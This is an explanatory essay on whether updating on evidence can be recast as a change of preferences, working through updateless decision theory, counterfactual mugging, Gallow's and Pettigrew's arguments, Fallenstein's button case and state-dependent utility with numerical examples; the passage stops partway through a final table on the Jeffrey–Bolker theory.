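# Whether updating on evidence is equivalent to a change of preferences

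## The claim, its source and the terms it uses

Bayesian decision theory describes an agent by how probable it thinks each possible state of the world is and how much it values each outcome. The agent picks the action whose outcomes are best on average, weighting each outcome by its probability. On the standard account, learning something changes the agent's probabilities but not its values. However, the agent would behave the same way if it kept its old probabilities and stopped caring about what happens in the possibilities that the evidence rules out.

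A bet on a die shows this. Anna can pay $3 for a ticket that returns $12 if a fair die, already thrown and hidden under a cup, shows a six. With no further information she should refuse, since a one in six chance of $12 is worth only $2. Then somebody who has looked under the cup truthfully tells her that the number is even. The chance of a six is now one in three, so the ticket is worth $4 and she buys it.

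Anna could also make the same purchase because her values changed. Suppose she still gives every face one chance in six but no longer cares what happens to her money if the face is odd. Buying loses her $3 on a two or a four and gains her $9 on a six. Weighting each outcome by one sixth gives a total of 50 cents, compared with nothing for refusing, so she buys. Someone who sees only the purchase cannot tell whether Anna changed her probabilities or her values.

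### Probabilities, utilities and policies

Anna's *prior* is the set of probabilities she gives to possible worlds before she receives the evidence. Her problem has six worlds, one for each face, and each has prior probability 1/6. The *evidence event*, E, is the set of worlds compatible with what she has learned, here {2, 4, 6}. The odd faces are *ruled-out possibilities*, meaning worlds outside E that had positive prior probability.

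*Conditionalization* is the standard rule for updating. It gives ruled-out worlds probability zero and rescales the rest so that they sum to one:

P(w | E) = P(w) / P(E) if w is in E, and 0 otherwise.

E has prior probability 1/2, so the probability of each even face rises from 1/6 to 1/3. The rule preserves the proportions among the probabilities of the worlds where E is true, so a two is still as likely as a six after the report.

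A *utility function* assigns a number, U(a, w), to the result of taking action a in world w. In the examples that follow, utility is dollars won or lost. The *expected utility* of an action is the sum, over all worlds, of P(w) × U(a, w). Buying the ticket has an expected utility of −$1 under the prior and +$1 under the conditionalized probabilities.

Utility can also depend on the state of the world in which a payoff arrives, in which case it is called *state-dependent utility*. For example, a thousand dollars may be worth more to someone whose roof has just collapsed than it would be if the roof were sound. The Anna who stopped caring about odd faces is an extreme case, because a dollar is worth a dollar to her if the face is even and nothing if it is odd. "The face is odd" has become a *null event* for her, meaning an event whose outcomes make no difference to her preferences. Events are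 normally null because they have probability zero, but this one still has probability 1/2.

A *policy* assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Anna might hear "even" or "odd", and she can buy or refuse in each case, so she has four policies. On average under the prior, buying only if she hears "even" gains 50 cents, never buying gains nothing, always buying loses $1, and buying only if she hears "odd" loses $1.50.

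The most important comparison is between an *updated agent* and an *updateless agent*. An updated agent chooses by its conditionalized probabilities and gives ruled-out possibilities no weight. An updateless agent chooses the policy that is best by its prior and follows that policy whatever it observes. The name is slightly misleading, because an updateless agent does respond to evidence. An updateless Anna buys on "even" and refuses on "odd", just as an updated Anna does, but she never replaces her prior.

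The updateless agent comes from Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the founding text of updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai treats the agent as a program that takes all its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. The agent has a list of programs that might describe the universe. For each output it could return, it works out how those programs would run, then returns the output with the highest expected utility. The procedure has no updating step. If a program on the list never gives the agent the input it has received, and does not depend on the agent's output in any other way, the agent can ignore that program because nothing it does makes a difference there. Dai points out that the agent does not need to set the program's probability to zero and rescale the others.

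Dai's original design picks an output for the input that has arrived. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) also describes Dai's improved version, UDT1.1, which evaluates every mapping from inputs to outputs, selects the best one and applies it to whichever input arrives. The change matters when the payoff on one observation depends on the choice the agent would make on another. Suppose someone shows an agent one face of a coin and offers it $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently on seeing the other face. An agent that decides for each face separately can end up taking $10 because it expects that it would take $10 on the other face, while an agent that compares whole policies takes $20 on both.

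### A case where the two agents disagree

The updated Anna and the updateless Anna make the same purchases. The standard example in which such agents act differently comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A being called Omega, which is perfectly honest and reliably predicts people's decisions, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100. On heads it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over the $100 on tails. You have to decide whether to pay after learning that the coin landed tails.

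By the prior, a policy of paying on tails is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails the sum looks quite different. Heads is now a ruled-out possibility, its conditionalized probability is zero, and paying is worth −$100 against $0 for refusing. So the updateless agent pays and the updated agent refuses.

Nesov's setup excludes some reasons you might otherwise have to pay. You will never meet Omega again, and you hear of the game only after the coin has landed, so you could not have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if you refused Omega. Such a contract would have made paying the cheaper option even after tails. Nesov also stipulates a deterministic coin, so even if quantum mechanics describes many parallel worlds, the coin lands the same way in nearly all of them, and no large population of your counterparts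 is collecting $10,000 elsewhere.

Dai writes the same problem as a short program, with heads and tails swapped. The agent starts with $100. In the branch where Omega asks for money, the agent ends with nothing if it pays and $100 if it refuses. In the other branch, it ends with $10,100 if Omega predicts payment and $100 if not. With a perfect predictor, the paying policy averages $5,050 and the refusing policy $100, which is the same difference of $4,950. Even with a far less accurate predictor, paying has the higher average under the prior as long as it raises the probability of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

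Economists who study dynamic choice have names for the two requirements that conflict here. *Dynamic consistency* requires that an agent's later preferences still favour the plan that was best beforehand. *Consequentialism* (unrelated to the ethical doctrine of that name) requires that preferences after learning E ignore what would have happened outside E. The updated agent satisfies consequentialism, but when it sees tails it abandons the plan that was best by the prior. The updateless agent keeps to that plan, but only by counting the $10,000 it will never receive as a reason to pay. In the die bet, Anna could satisfy both requirements. Whether one ought to pay Omega is a separate dispute.

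### Caring and considering

The claim that updating amounts to a change in what an agent cares about comes from an online exchange between Nesov and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. They were discussing UDT2, a later variant of updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent goes back to an earlier state of knowledge, spends a little time looking for a good policy from there, and applies that policy to what it knows now. Ngo doubted that an earlier self who knew so little could know what to value, and was exploring whether values might also change along the way. Nesov answered that UDT had always assumed a fixed preference, separate from knowledge. He said the theory was motivated partly by the fact that updating makes an agent stop caring about the possibilities its evidence has ruled out.

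Ngo objected to the word "caring" because he thought that ceasing to consider a possibility was different from ceasing to care about it in principle. With one brief exception, the discussions of UDT he had seen were about moving an agent's state of knowledge forwards or backwards, not about the agent ceasing to care about anything. His distinction matches ordinary speech. Someone who learns that a friend's plane has landed safely stops considering the possibility of a crash, but people wouldn't say she has stopped caring whether her friend dies.

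Nesov replied that UDT lets an agent's decisions depend on possibilities it has ruled out, while an updated agent's decisions never can unless it uses something like UDT. He therefore called the updated agent "functionally indistinguishable" from one whose preferences about those possibilities are different or undefined. "Not caring" seemed to him an apt informal description of this, and compatible with the agent's utility function staying unchanged on the ruled-out worlds. Similarly, he said, one can describe an updating agent either as changing its probability distribution or as keeping its original prior.

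Ngo agreed that an updated agent cannot use ruled-out possibilities in its decisions, and apologised for loose phrasing. He maintained his wider complaint that it is misleading to picture an agent as having its prior and utility function from the beginning. Nesov defended the picture as a simplifying assumption. He said nearly everyone had made it until recently, so it was the right one to use when interpreting what they wrote.

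### Four readings of one update

In a reply of only a few sentences, Nesov mixed together four distinct descriptions, each of which fits Anna after she hears "even".

In the textbook description, her *probabilities changed*. Odd faces now have probability zero, each even face has probability 1/3, and her utility function is unchanged. Buying is worth $1.

Alternatively, her *utilities* may have changed. Every face keeps its probability of 1/6, but all outcomes on odd faces now have the same utility, say zero, whatever she does. Buying is now worth 50 cents, half the previous figure, because E still has probability 1/2 rather than 1. Refusing is worth zero either way, so her choice is the same.

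Her *preferences may instead have become undefined* outside E, which is easy to confuse with indifference. Suppose two tickets pay the same on every even face and different amounts on a three. If Anna is indifferent about odd faces, she has compared the tickets and ranks them as equally good. If her preferences there are undefined, she has no basis for comparing the payments on a three, and any ranking she has covers only what the tickets pay on even faces.

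On the remaining description, Anna has *kept her prior* and her utility function, but acts on only part of the prior. She still thinks a three had one chance in six, and would still rather win money on a three than lose it. But when she decides, she adds up probability times utility over only the worlds in E. This again gives 50 cents for buying. An updateless agent also keeps its prior but acts on all of it, so it pays Omega where Anna, on this description, would refuse.

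### Equivalent over which problems?

Two agents are *functionally equivalent* over a class of decision problems if they make the same choices in every problem in that class. A claim that two agents are equivalent is therefore incomplete without a specified class.

Dai's own examples show how much depends on it. In one of them an urn holds five red and five white balls. The agent must announce, before each draw, a probability that the next ball will be red, and it earns the logarithm of whatever probability it gave to the colour that appears. Suppose the first ball is red. An updated agent announces 4/9, because four of the nine remaining balls are red. An updateless agent has to fix in advance the number x that it will announce after a first red. By the prior, red followed by red has probability 2/9 and red followed by white has probability 5/18, so x contributes

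(2/9) × log x + (5/18) × log(1 − x)

to its expected score. That expression is largest at x = 4/9. The updateless agent announces the conditionalized probability without ever having conditionalized. Even a direct request for probabilities, with money riding on the answer, fails to separate the two agents here.

In the urn and die problems, an agent's choice after one observation does not affect its payoffs in worlds where it would have observed something else. In all problems of this kind, updated and updateless agents with the same prior and utilities can make the same choices. The equivalence fails in counterfactual mugging, because what the agent would do if the coin landed tails determines what it receives if the coin lands heads.

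The four readings can disagree when evidence is retracted. Suppose Anna's informant admits to having misread the die, so that she again knows nothing about the face. If she kept her prior, she stops restricting it to even faces, values the purchase at −$1 and refuses. If her probabilities changed, she still treats the odd faces as impossible and buys, because conditionalization can never raise a probability from zero. If her utilities changed and nothing has changed them back, she also buys. A careful modeller would allow for a mistake by taking the evidence to be "the informant said 'even'" rather than "the face is even". This removes retractions from the class of problems, and the readings agree again on the problems that remain.

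## How an update can be rewritten as a change of utility

Anna bought the same ticket whether her probabilities had changed or her utilities had. Her case was not special, as a few lines of algebra show. Let S(a) be the part of an action's expected utility that comes from worlds in E, calculated with the prior:

S(a) = the sum, over all worlds w in E, of P(w) × U(a, w).

An updated agent uses the weights P(w) / P(E) instead of P(w), so it values an action at

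S(a) / P(E).

Now take an agent that keeps its prior, but for which every outcome outside E has the same utility, k. The worlds in E contribute S(a) to its total. The other worlds have a combined prior probability of 1 − P(E), and each contributes k times its own probability, so this agent values an action at

S(a) + k(1 − P(E)).

One agent divides S(a) by a positive number and the other adds a number to it. If P(E) and k are the same for every action, neither step changes the order of the actions, so both agents rank them by S(a).

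For an example with three worlds and two actions, suppose Anna also runs a market stall and must decide tonight whether to stock ice cream or umbrellas for tomorrow.

| | Sun | Cloud | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Profit from ice cream | $100 | $20 | −$10 |
| Profit from umbrellas | $10 | $40 | $90 |

With no further information, she should stock umbrellas, which have an expected profit of $59, against $21 for ice cream. Then a perfectly reliable forecaster tells her that it will stay dry. E therefore contains sun and cloud, and P(E) is 0.5. Conditionalization raises the probability of sun to 0.4 and of cloud to 0.6. The expected profit is now $52 for ice cream and $28 for umbrellas, so she switches.

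Suppose instead that she still gives rain a probability of 0.5 but assigns utility k to every outcome in which it rains. Her expected utility is then S(a) + 0.5k, which is 26 + 0.5k for ice cream and 14 + 0.5k for umbrellas. These totals are 26 and 14 if k is 0, 76 and 64 if k is 100, and −474 and −486 if k is −1,000, so ice cream is ahead by 12 whatever the value of k.

The updated Anna sees a lead of 24, twice as large, but both versions of Anna would pay the same amount to change an order. Suppose she has already ordered umbrellas and the supplier charges a fee to swap them. The updated Anna will pay up to $24. So will the Anna whose utilities changed, because she minds losing the fee only if the day is dry, which has a probability of one half under her prior. A $24 fee therefore lowers her expected utility by 12 units, exactly what she gains from the swap.

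### Choosing beliefs by the same sum

The constant can differ between ruled-out worlds. Drizzle could have utility 5 and a thunderstorm −80, as long as neither figure depends on what Anna stocks. *Learning and Value Change* (Gallow 2019) uses this more general version in a setting where the agent chooses a set of beliefs.

Gallow contributes to a debate about whether the pursuit of accuracy alone can explain the rules of rational belief. Participants treat adopting a set of *credences*, or degrees of belief, as an action whose utility in a world is the accuracy of those credences there. Philosophers usually want the measure of accuracy to be *proper*, which means that expected accuracy calculated with any probability function is higher for that function than for any alternative. But this makes learning hard to explain, because if Anna judges possible new credences by her prior, her prior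 always comes out best, even after the forecaster has spoken.

Gallow's solution is that learning E makes it rational to stop valuing accuracy in worlds outside E. Those worlds then add the same constant to the expected value of any credences the agent might adopt, so the agent chooses the credences with the highest S(a). S(a) equals P(E) times the expected accuracy calculated with the conditionalized probabilities. Because the accuracy measure is proper, adopting the conditionalized probabilities as credences maximizes S(a).

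We can score Anna's credences by their negative squared error across the three worlds, so that higher is better, and compare only credences that obey the laws of probability. By her prior, keeping her old credences has an expected score of −0.62, while changing them to 0.4 for sun, 0.6 for cloud and zero for rain has an expected score of −1.00, so she has no reason to change. If we then change the scoring so that every set of credences scores zero in the rain, the expected scores become −0.43 for keeping her old credences and −0.24 for changing them, so she should change.

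In the stall example, a change in Anna's utilities was another way to describe her update, and under that description she still thought rain was as likely as not. Here, the change in her utilities causes her to adopt the conditionalized probabilities.

Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew had earlier derived conditionalization by maximizing S(a) directly, without changing the agent's values. On this reading, an agent keeps its prior and acts on only part of it. Gallow objected that the weights in S(a) do not sum to one (Anna's sum to 0.5), so the usual justifications for maximizing expected utility do not apply. Pettigrew accepted this objection for a time and used Gallow's version in a book. *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (Pettigrew 2023) returns to the original rule and defends it with a theorem adapted from Martin Peterson and Kenny Easwaran.

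The theorem starts from an agent that already has probabilities and utilities, and asks how it should combine them. Besides some basic consistency, it assumes that:

- the agent prefers an option that is better in every world in E;
- describing the worlds in finer detail does not change its preferences;
- it is indifferent between two options if one is better by some amount in one world in E, the other is better by the same amount in an equally probable world in E, and they are otherwise alike.

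An agent that meets these conditions must rank options by S(a).

For Anna's stall, we can divide sun into two slices and cloud into three, each with probability 0.1. Ice cream pays $100 in each sun slice and $20 in each cloud slice. By the indifference condition, moving money between equally probable slices makes an option neither better nor worse, so Anna can level out the payments to $52 in all five slices for ice cream and $28 for umbrellas. Ice cream is then better in every dry slice, so she must prefer it. These amounts equal the expected profits that the updated Anna calculated, but this Anna reached them without conditionalizing.

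Under both rules, an agent should adopt the same credences, so Gallow and Pettigrew disagree only about why. S(a) does differ from ordinary expected utility if an agent has evidence and fails to respond to it. Suppose Anna has received the forecast but is distracted and still gives rain a probability of one half. Ice cream then has the higher S(a), while umbrellas have the higher expected utility on her actual credences. Gallow raised a case of this kind in reply to Pettigrew, who accepted the consequence that it is not fully rational to maximize expected utility using credences that should have changed but have not.

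Evidence does not always rule anything out. A less confident forecaster might only lower Anna's probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.2. *Jeffrey conditionalization*, the usual rule for such cases, then raises sun to 0.32 and cloud to 0.48, keeping the ratio between them. In *Jeffrey Conditionalization and Value Changes*, Park extends Gallow's account to this kind of partial learning and argues that at least the ratios within each group should stay fixed. At the stall, Anna could get the same ranking by keeping her prior and multiplying her utilities by 1.6 in dry worlds and by 0.4 in rainy ones. This is an instance of a general trade-off between probability and utility.

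### Keeping both the prior and the utilities

An agent can also make the updated agent's choice without changing her probabilities or her utilities. Suppose Anna hears that it will stay dry, keeps her prior, and still cares about money in the rain as much as ever. She is deciding only what to stock if she hears "dry". That choice doesn't affect what she earns in the rain, because if it were going to rain she would have heard "rain" and could have chosen differently. The earlier totals over all three worlds, which favored umbrellas by $59 to $21, don't apply here because they assume that she stocks the same thing whatever the forecaster says.

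She should therefore compare policies:

| | Umbrellas on "rain" | Ice cream on "rain" |
|---|---|---|
| Ice cream on "dry" | $71 | $21 |
| Umbrellas on "dry" | $59 | $9 |

Whatever she would do on "rain", ice cream on "dry" is better by $12. In general, this agent values an action at

S(a) + C,

where C is the contribution of everything that happens outside E. C takes the place of k(1 − P(E)) in the earlier formula. It can be large, and it can include outcomes that matter a great deal to her, but it is the same for both actions and so cannot affect the choice between them.

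Statisticians use this result routinely. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, a set of lecture notes from 2026, describes how finding the best policy "decouples across observations" into a separate problem for each one. An agent can then forget everything about an observation except the conditionalized probabilities it leads to. *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory*, a chapter of statistics course notes, contains the corresponding theorem that a rule that minimizes expected loss after each observation also minimizes expected loss under the prior. This follows because if no other rule does better after any single observation, none can do better on average over all of them.

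The chapter also works through an example using only the prior. Urn 1 holds 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls, and urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. Somebody picks an urn at random and draws one ball, and you must say which urn it came from. Naming urn 2 when the ball came from urn 1 costs 10, and the opposite mistake costs 6. If r, b and g are your probabilities of naming urn 1 on seeing red, blue and green, your expected loss is

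5 + 0.7r + 0.2b − 2.9g.

Each letter appears in its own term, so you can choose each one separately. The best policy is to name urn 1 only when you see green, which gives an expected loss of 2.1.

An agent that updates reaches the same policy by considering each colour separately. After a red ball, urn 1 has probability 0.2. Naming urn 1 then has an expected loss of 4.8, which is 2.8 more than the expected loss of 2 for naming urn 2. The probability of drawing a red ball is 0.25, and multiplying 2.8 by 0.25 gives 0.7, the coefficient of r. The other two coefficients arise in the same way, so the prior calculation contains the updated agent's comparisons, each multiplied by the probability of the observation.

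### The two conditions

The urn problem works out so neatly because of two assumptions in its setup. The chance of drawing a red ball does not depend on what you would say if you saw one. Your loss depends on the urn and on the answer you give, and not on the answers you would have given to other colours. Stated for any E, the conditions are:

1. The agent's choice does not affect whether it observes E.
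2. The agent's choice does not affect outcomes outside E.

The agent that keeps its prior and utilities is guaranteed to match the updated agent only if both conditions hold. The agent that is indifferent to worlds outside E needs only the condition about observation, because outcomes in those worlds affect neither its choices nor the updated agent's. In counterfactual mugging, where refusing on tails costs the agent $10,000 on heads, the indifferent agent and the updated agent both refuse, while the agent that keeps its prior and utilities pays. Gallow's argument about credences likewise excludes problems in which the agent's act and the state of the world depend on each other.

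The same point about counterfactual mugging came up in a discussion of Benja Fallenstein's *SUDT* (2014). SUDT (Simple Updateless Decision Theory) is a simplified model of an updateless agent in which a world and a policy together determine an outcome. A reader objected that paying looked inevitable only because the model assumed an agent that cares about worlds it does not inhabit. An agent that doesn't care about them could use the same theory and refuse to pay.

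Fallenstein agreed that one could reinterpret updating as a change of utility, by assigning the same constant utility to every outcome in which the deciding observer does not exist. In counterfactual mugging this gives the same result as updating, because Omega's coin alone determines whether you face the request. But Fallenstein doubted that the method would work where the agent's own decision determines whether it exists as a conscious observer.

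### Fallenstein's two theories

In a follow-up post in February 2014, Fallenstein compared two ways of extending updating to such problems. Both use a function m, which equals 1 if the agent would exist and make the observation in a given world under a given policy, and 0 otherwise. N is the sum, over all worlds, of P(w) × m × utility. D is the sum of P(w) × m, which is the prior probability that the agent makes the observation. Both sums can vary with the policy.

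*Naive Bayesian decision theory* applies Bayes' rule separately to each policy and picks the one with the highest N / D. *Pseudo-Bayesian decision theory*, as Fallenstein called it, picks the policy with the highest N. It treats an update as indifference to worlds in which one does not exist as the observer, giving all of them a utility of zero.

If m does not depend on the policy, D is the same for every policy, so the fraction is largest exactly when its numerator is largest. The two theories therefore agree. This is the earlier equivalence with k set to zero, and it relies on the same condition, that the choice must not affect whether the agent makes the observation.

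Fallenstein then described a case that violates this condition. You wake in the year 2100 and Omega hands you a button. Pressing it costs you a dollar and does nothing else. Omega explains that one of two things has happened: either humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that you would press, or humanity has died out and Omega predicted that you would not. In any other situation it would have woken you without giving you a button. (Fallenstein's original penalty was far worse than a dollar, but Fallenstein later agreed that a small loss would have made the point just as well.)

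You should obviously keep your dollar. Humanity's fate does not depend on the button, and your decision affects only whether you lose a dollar and when Omega offers you the chance to lose it. To see what the theories recommend, suppose humanity was equally likely to flourish or die out, its survival is worth a million dollars to you, and Omega's predictions are wrong 1% of the time.

| | Press | Do not press |
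|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayesian | $989,999 | $10,000 |
| Pseudo-Bayesian | $494,999.50 | $5,000 |
| Updateless | $499,999.50 | $500,000 |

An agent that follows naive Bayesian theory presses the button. Being handed the button makes it 99% likely that humanity survived if the agent is one who presses, but only 1% likely if it isn't, and the agent counts this difference as a benefit of pressing. An updateless agent considers every world, including those in which it receives no button. Humanity has a 50% chance of surviving under either policy, so the only effect of a policy of pressing is a 50% chance of losing a dollar.

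Reinterpreting the update as indifference does not help, because an agent that follows pseudo-Bayesian theory also presses the button. The agent has a one in two chance of receiving the button under either policy, so D is the same for both policies and the two theories must give the same recommendation. The policies differ in which worlds contain the button. An agent that cares only about worlds where it holds the button will choose a policy that puts the button in the good worlds, even though this does nothing for humanity.

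### When the constant starts to matter

The two theories can also disagree. Take two equally probable worlds. Under policy x, the agent makes the observation only in world 1, where it gets a utility of 10. Under policy y, it makes the observation in both worlds and gets 10 in world 1 and 4 in world 2. An agent that updates values x at 10 and y at 7, so it prefers x. An agent that is indifferent to worlds where it does not make the observation gives those worlds a fixed utility of k. It values x at 5 plus half of k and y at 7, so it prefers y if k is less than 4.

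| | Policy x | Policy y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating | 10 | 7 | x |
| Indifference, k = 0 | 5 | 7 | y |
| Indifference, k = 12 | 11 | 7 | x |

Updating favours x because x removes the worse world from the average. The indifferent agent still counts that world, so it compares the 4 it would get there under y with the value k it assigns to not being there to observe anything. It prefers x only if k is greater than 4, so its choice depends on k, which made no difference in the example of Anna's stall.

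No single value of k reproduces updating in every problem of this kind. If the utilities 10 and 4 become 20 and 15, an agent that updates still prefers x, by 20 to 17.5. The agent with k = 12 made the same choice as the updating agent with the original utilities, but it now values x at 16 and prefers y. An updateless agent also needs to know what actually happens in world 2 under policy x, which neither method uses.

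Fallenstein's main objection to pseudo-Bayesian theory is that, because of this constant, adding the same number to the utility of every outcome can change an agent's behaviour. Ordinary utility has no natural zero, so such a shift should leave every comparison of expected utilities the same. If we subtract 10 from the utilities in the original example, x gives 0 and y gives 0 and −6, and an agent that updates still prefers x. But the agent with k = 0, which used to prefer y, now values x at 0 and y at −3 and so prefers x.

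The problem is clearest when an agent decides whether to bring itself into existence. Suppose Omega will create the agent only if it predicts that the agent will press a certain button. A pseudo-Bayesian agent presses the button if the resulting world has a utility above zero, so it needs a utility for not existing. Bayesian updating has no such utility. Fallenstein could find the idea of one in intuitions about what is valuable, but not in intuitions about how to respond to evidence.

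Fallenstein saw two ways to defend the theory. The first is that an agent might really have these preferences, in which case it should use updateless decision theory with them and press the button in 2100. But it would have to be indifferent even to a version of itself that was identical until five seconds ago and then did not receive the button. Fallenstein thought hardly anyone has such preferences, though Wei Dai suggested in reply that an agent might care less about such worlds without being completely indifferent. The second defense is that the zeros might be only a mathematical device for expressing an update, but then it is unclear why the device requires a quantity that updating does not.

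Fallenstein considered one other repair, in which the agent rules out a world only if no available policy would lead it to make the observation there. This gives the right answer in the button case. Each combination of humanity's fate and Omega's accuracy leads to the button under one policy or the other, so the agent rules out nothing and keeps its dollar. However, adding or removing an available action could then change which worlds count as possible, and Fallenstein rejected the rule as ad hoc. Fallenstein found no better way to update in these problems and concluded that one should use the updateless theory instead.

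## Why choices alone do not separate probability from utility

An update can affect choices in the same way as a change of utility, because expected utility depends only on the product P(w) × U(a, w) in each world. If we double the probability of a world and halve the utility of everything that could happen there, the agent makes the same choices as before.

We can do this to every world at once, with a different factor for each. Take any positive numbers f(w) and let

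P*(w) = f(w) × P(w) / F

U*(a, w) = U(a, w) / f(w),

where F is the sum of f(w) × P(w) over all worlds, which makes the new probabilities sum to one. Every action now has 1/F times its old expected utility, so the ranking stays the same. The factors are arbitrary, so P* can be any set of probabilities that is positive wherever P is. They cannot be zero, which is why the worlds that Anna ruled out needed a separate treatment, with constant utility.

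*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) illustrates the problem with a story adapted from letters between the statistician Leonard Savage and the economist Robert Aumann. A man paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome may recover within the year. His wife can buy insurance for $10,000 that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she is indifferent about buying it. She would lose $10,000 if he recovered and gain $90,000 if he did not, so if a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery.

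But she might value money more if he recovers, because they could spend it together. If a dollar is then worth 81 times as much to her, the same indifference means she gives him only a 10% chance of recovering.

| | Probability of recovery | Value of $1 if he recovers | Value of $1 if he does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic wife | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Pessimistic wife | 0.1 | 9 | 1/9 |

In thousands of dollars, the insurance is worth −0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 0 to the optimist and −0.1 × 9 × 10 + 0.9 × (1/9) × 90 = 0 to the pessimist. If the premium fell to $5,000, both would value the policy at 5. They would also assign the same value to every other bet on his health.

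Paying the wife to state her probability does not separate it from her utility. Economists often use a quadratic scoring rule, which might pay her $100 × (1 − (1 − r)²), where r is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurs. An agent who values a dollar equally in both cases does best by reporting her true probability. But Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, calculates that the pessimistic wife will report 90%, just as the optimist does. No other such rule can fix this, because each one is a menu of bets, and two people who rank all bets alike will choose the same bet from any menu.

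### The assumption behind unique probabilities

Savage in 1954, and Aumann with Frank Anscombe in 1963, nevertheless derived a unique probability for every event from an agent's choices. Anscombe and Aumann did it by comparing uncertain events with lotteries whose chances are known. Suppose the wife can choose between a ticket that wins a prize if her husband recovers and a ticket that wins the same prize with a known chance p whether or not he recovers. Anscombe and Aumann take the probability she assigns to his recovery to be the p at which she is indifferent between the tickets.

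The optimist is indifferent at p = 0.9, which is the correct answer. For the pessimist, the first ticket is worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 times the prize, and the second is worth p × (0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9) = p times the prize. She is therefore also indifferent at p = 0.9, which is wrong because her probability is 0.1. The procedure works only if winning the prize matters equally in every state.

The axiom meant to secure this requires that if an agent prefers one prize or lottery to another given some event that matters to her, she has the same preference given any other such event. Savage's third postulate is essentially the same. Both wives satisfy the axiom, since each prefers more money to less whether or not her husband recovers. It restricts how an agent ranks prizes within each state, but not how much the difference between two prizes matters in one state compared with another.

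The decision theorist Robert Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, points out that an agent can satisfy the axiom while her utilities have a different scale in each state, and that these scale factors affect choices exactly as beliefs do. He therefore calls the assumption of state-independent utilities "ultimately arbitrary and untestable". Many pairs of probabilities and utilities fit the wife's choices. Savage's approach picks the one with the same utilities in both states and treats its probabilities as her beliefs, but nothing she chooses shows that this pair is the right one.

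An observer can never confirm from choices that utility is state-independent, but can sometimes refute it. In a variant that Tsakas describes, the wife values q dollars at q² if her husband recovers and at q if he does not. She would prefer an even chance of $100,000 to a certain $50,000 if he recovered, but would be indifferent between them if he did not. No single utility function fits both attitudes.

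Savage knew about the problem and told Aumann that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Some theorists see no problem, because every pair of probabilities and utilities that fits the wife's choices predicts the same future bets. Tsakas replies that people want to know beliefs for reasons other than predicting bets. Suppose the husband's employer will renew his contract only if his chance of recovery exceeds 80%, and relies on his wife's opinion. The employer should then renew only if she is the optimist.

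Nau responds by giving up on measuring belief by itself. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti had defined an agent's probabilities as the rates at which she will bet money, even though those rates can also depend on how much she values money in each state. *De Finetti was Right* (Nau 2001) defends this definition against later attempts to separate probability from utility with hypothetical bets on abstract prizes. *Coherent decision analysis with inseparable probabilities and utilities* (Nau 1995) had already shown that some small money gambles reveal probabilities distorted by the value of money, and others reveal utilities with the reciprocal distortion. An adviser can work out which decision is best for the agent without removing these distortions, but someone who wants to know her beliefs for another purpose has to remove them.

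### Probability and desirability in the Jeffrey–Bolker theory

So far the observer has seen only bets, which show how much the wife wants money in each state but not whether she would prefer her husband to recover. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed and the mathematician Ethan Bolker axiomatized, includes such preferences but still does not produce unique probabilities.

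In this theory an agent ranks propositions, such as "he recovers" or "I buy the insurance and he recovers". Each proposition A has both a probability P(A) and a desirability V(A), which measures how good it would be to learn that A is true. Desirability is an average over the ways a proposition could be true. If A and B cannot both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

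Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a swim with friends. How desirable the swim is depends partly on how likely the swimmer is to get cramp, and how desirable it is to swim and get cramp depends on how likely the swimmer is then to drown. Bolker-Jeffrey theory assumes that one can always divide a proposition further in this way.

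Preferences carry some information about probability here. Suppose A and B are equally desirable, C is better than both, and no two of the three can be true together. If A is less probable than B, then C makes up a larger share of the probability of "A or C" than of "B or C", so the agent prefers "A or C" to "B or C". If she is indifferent between the two, A and B must be equally probable.

But this information is not enough to fix the probabilities. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, discusses how far preferences determine the two functions, and Broome gives the theorem in full. Another pair P′ and V′ represents the same preferences exactly when there are numbers a, b, c and d such that

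P′(A) = P(A) × (cV(A) + d)

V′(A) = (aV(A) + b) / (cV(A) + d),

subject to three constraints:

- ad − bc > 0, so that better propositions remain better;
- cV(T) + d = 1, where T is a proposition true in every world, so that the total probability is one;
- cV(A) + d > 0 for every proposition A that could be true, so that its probability stays positive.

The formulas work because P and the product P × V both add up over mutually exclusive propositions. P′ is a linear combination of the two, so it adds up as well. P′ × V′ is another linear combination of them, so V′ is still a probability-weighted average, as required. If c is zero, d must be one, and the only freedom left is the usual choice of zero and unit for utility. If c is not zero, the transformation changes the probabilities.

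Anna's stall gives an example with new numbers. Suppose she has not decided what to stock, gives each option a probability of one half, and thinks rain is 50% likely whichever she chooses. Let a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/4 and d = 1. Then V(T) = 0, so the second constraint holds, and cV + d is always at least one half.

| | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream and dry | 0.25 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
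| Ice cream and rain | 0.25 | −2 | 0.125 | −4 |
| Umbrellas and dry | 0.25 | −2 | 0.125 | −4 |
| Umbrellas and rain | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ice cream | 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.8 |
| Umbrellas | 0.5 | −1 | 0.375 | −1.33 |

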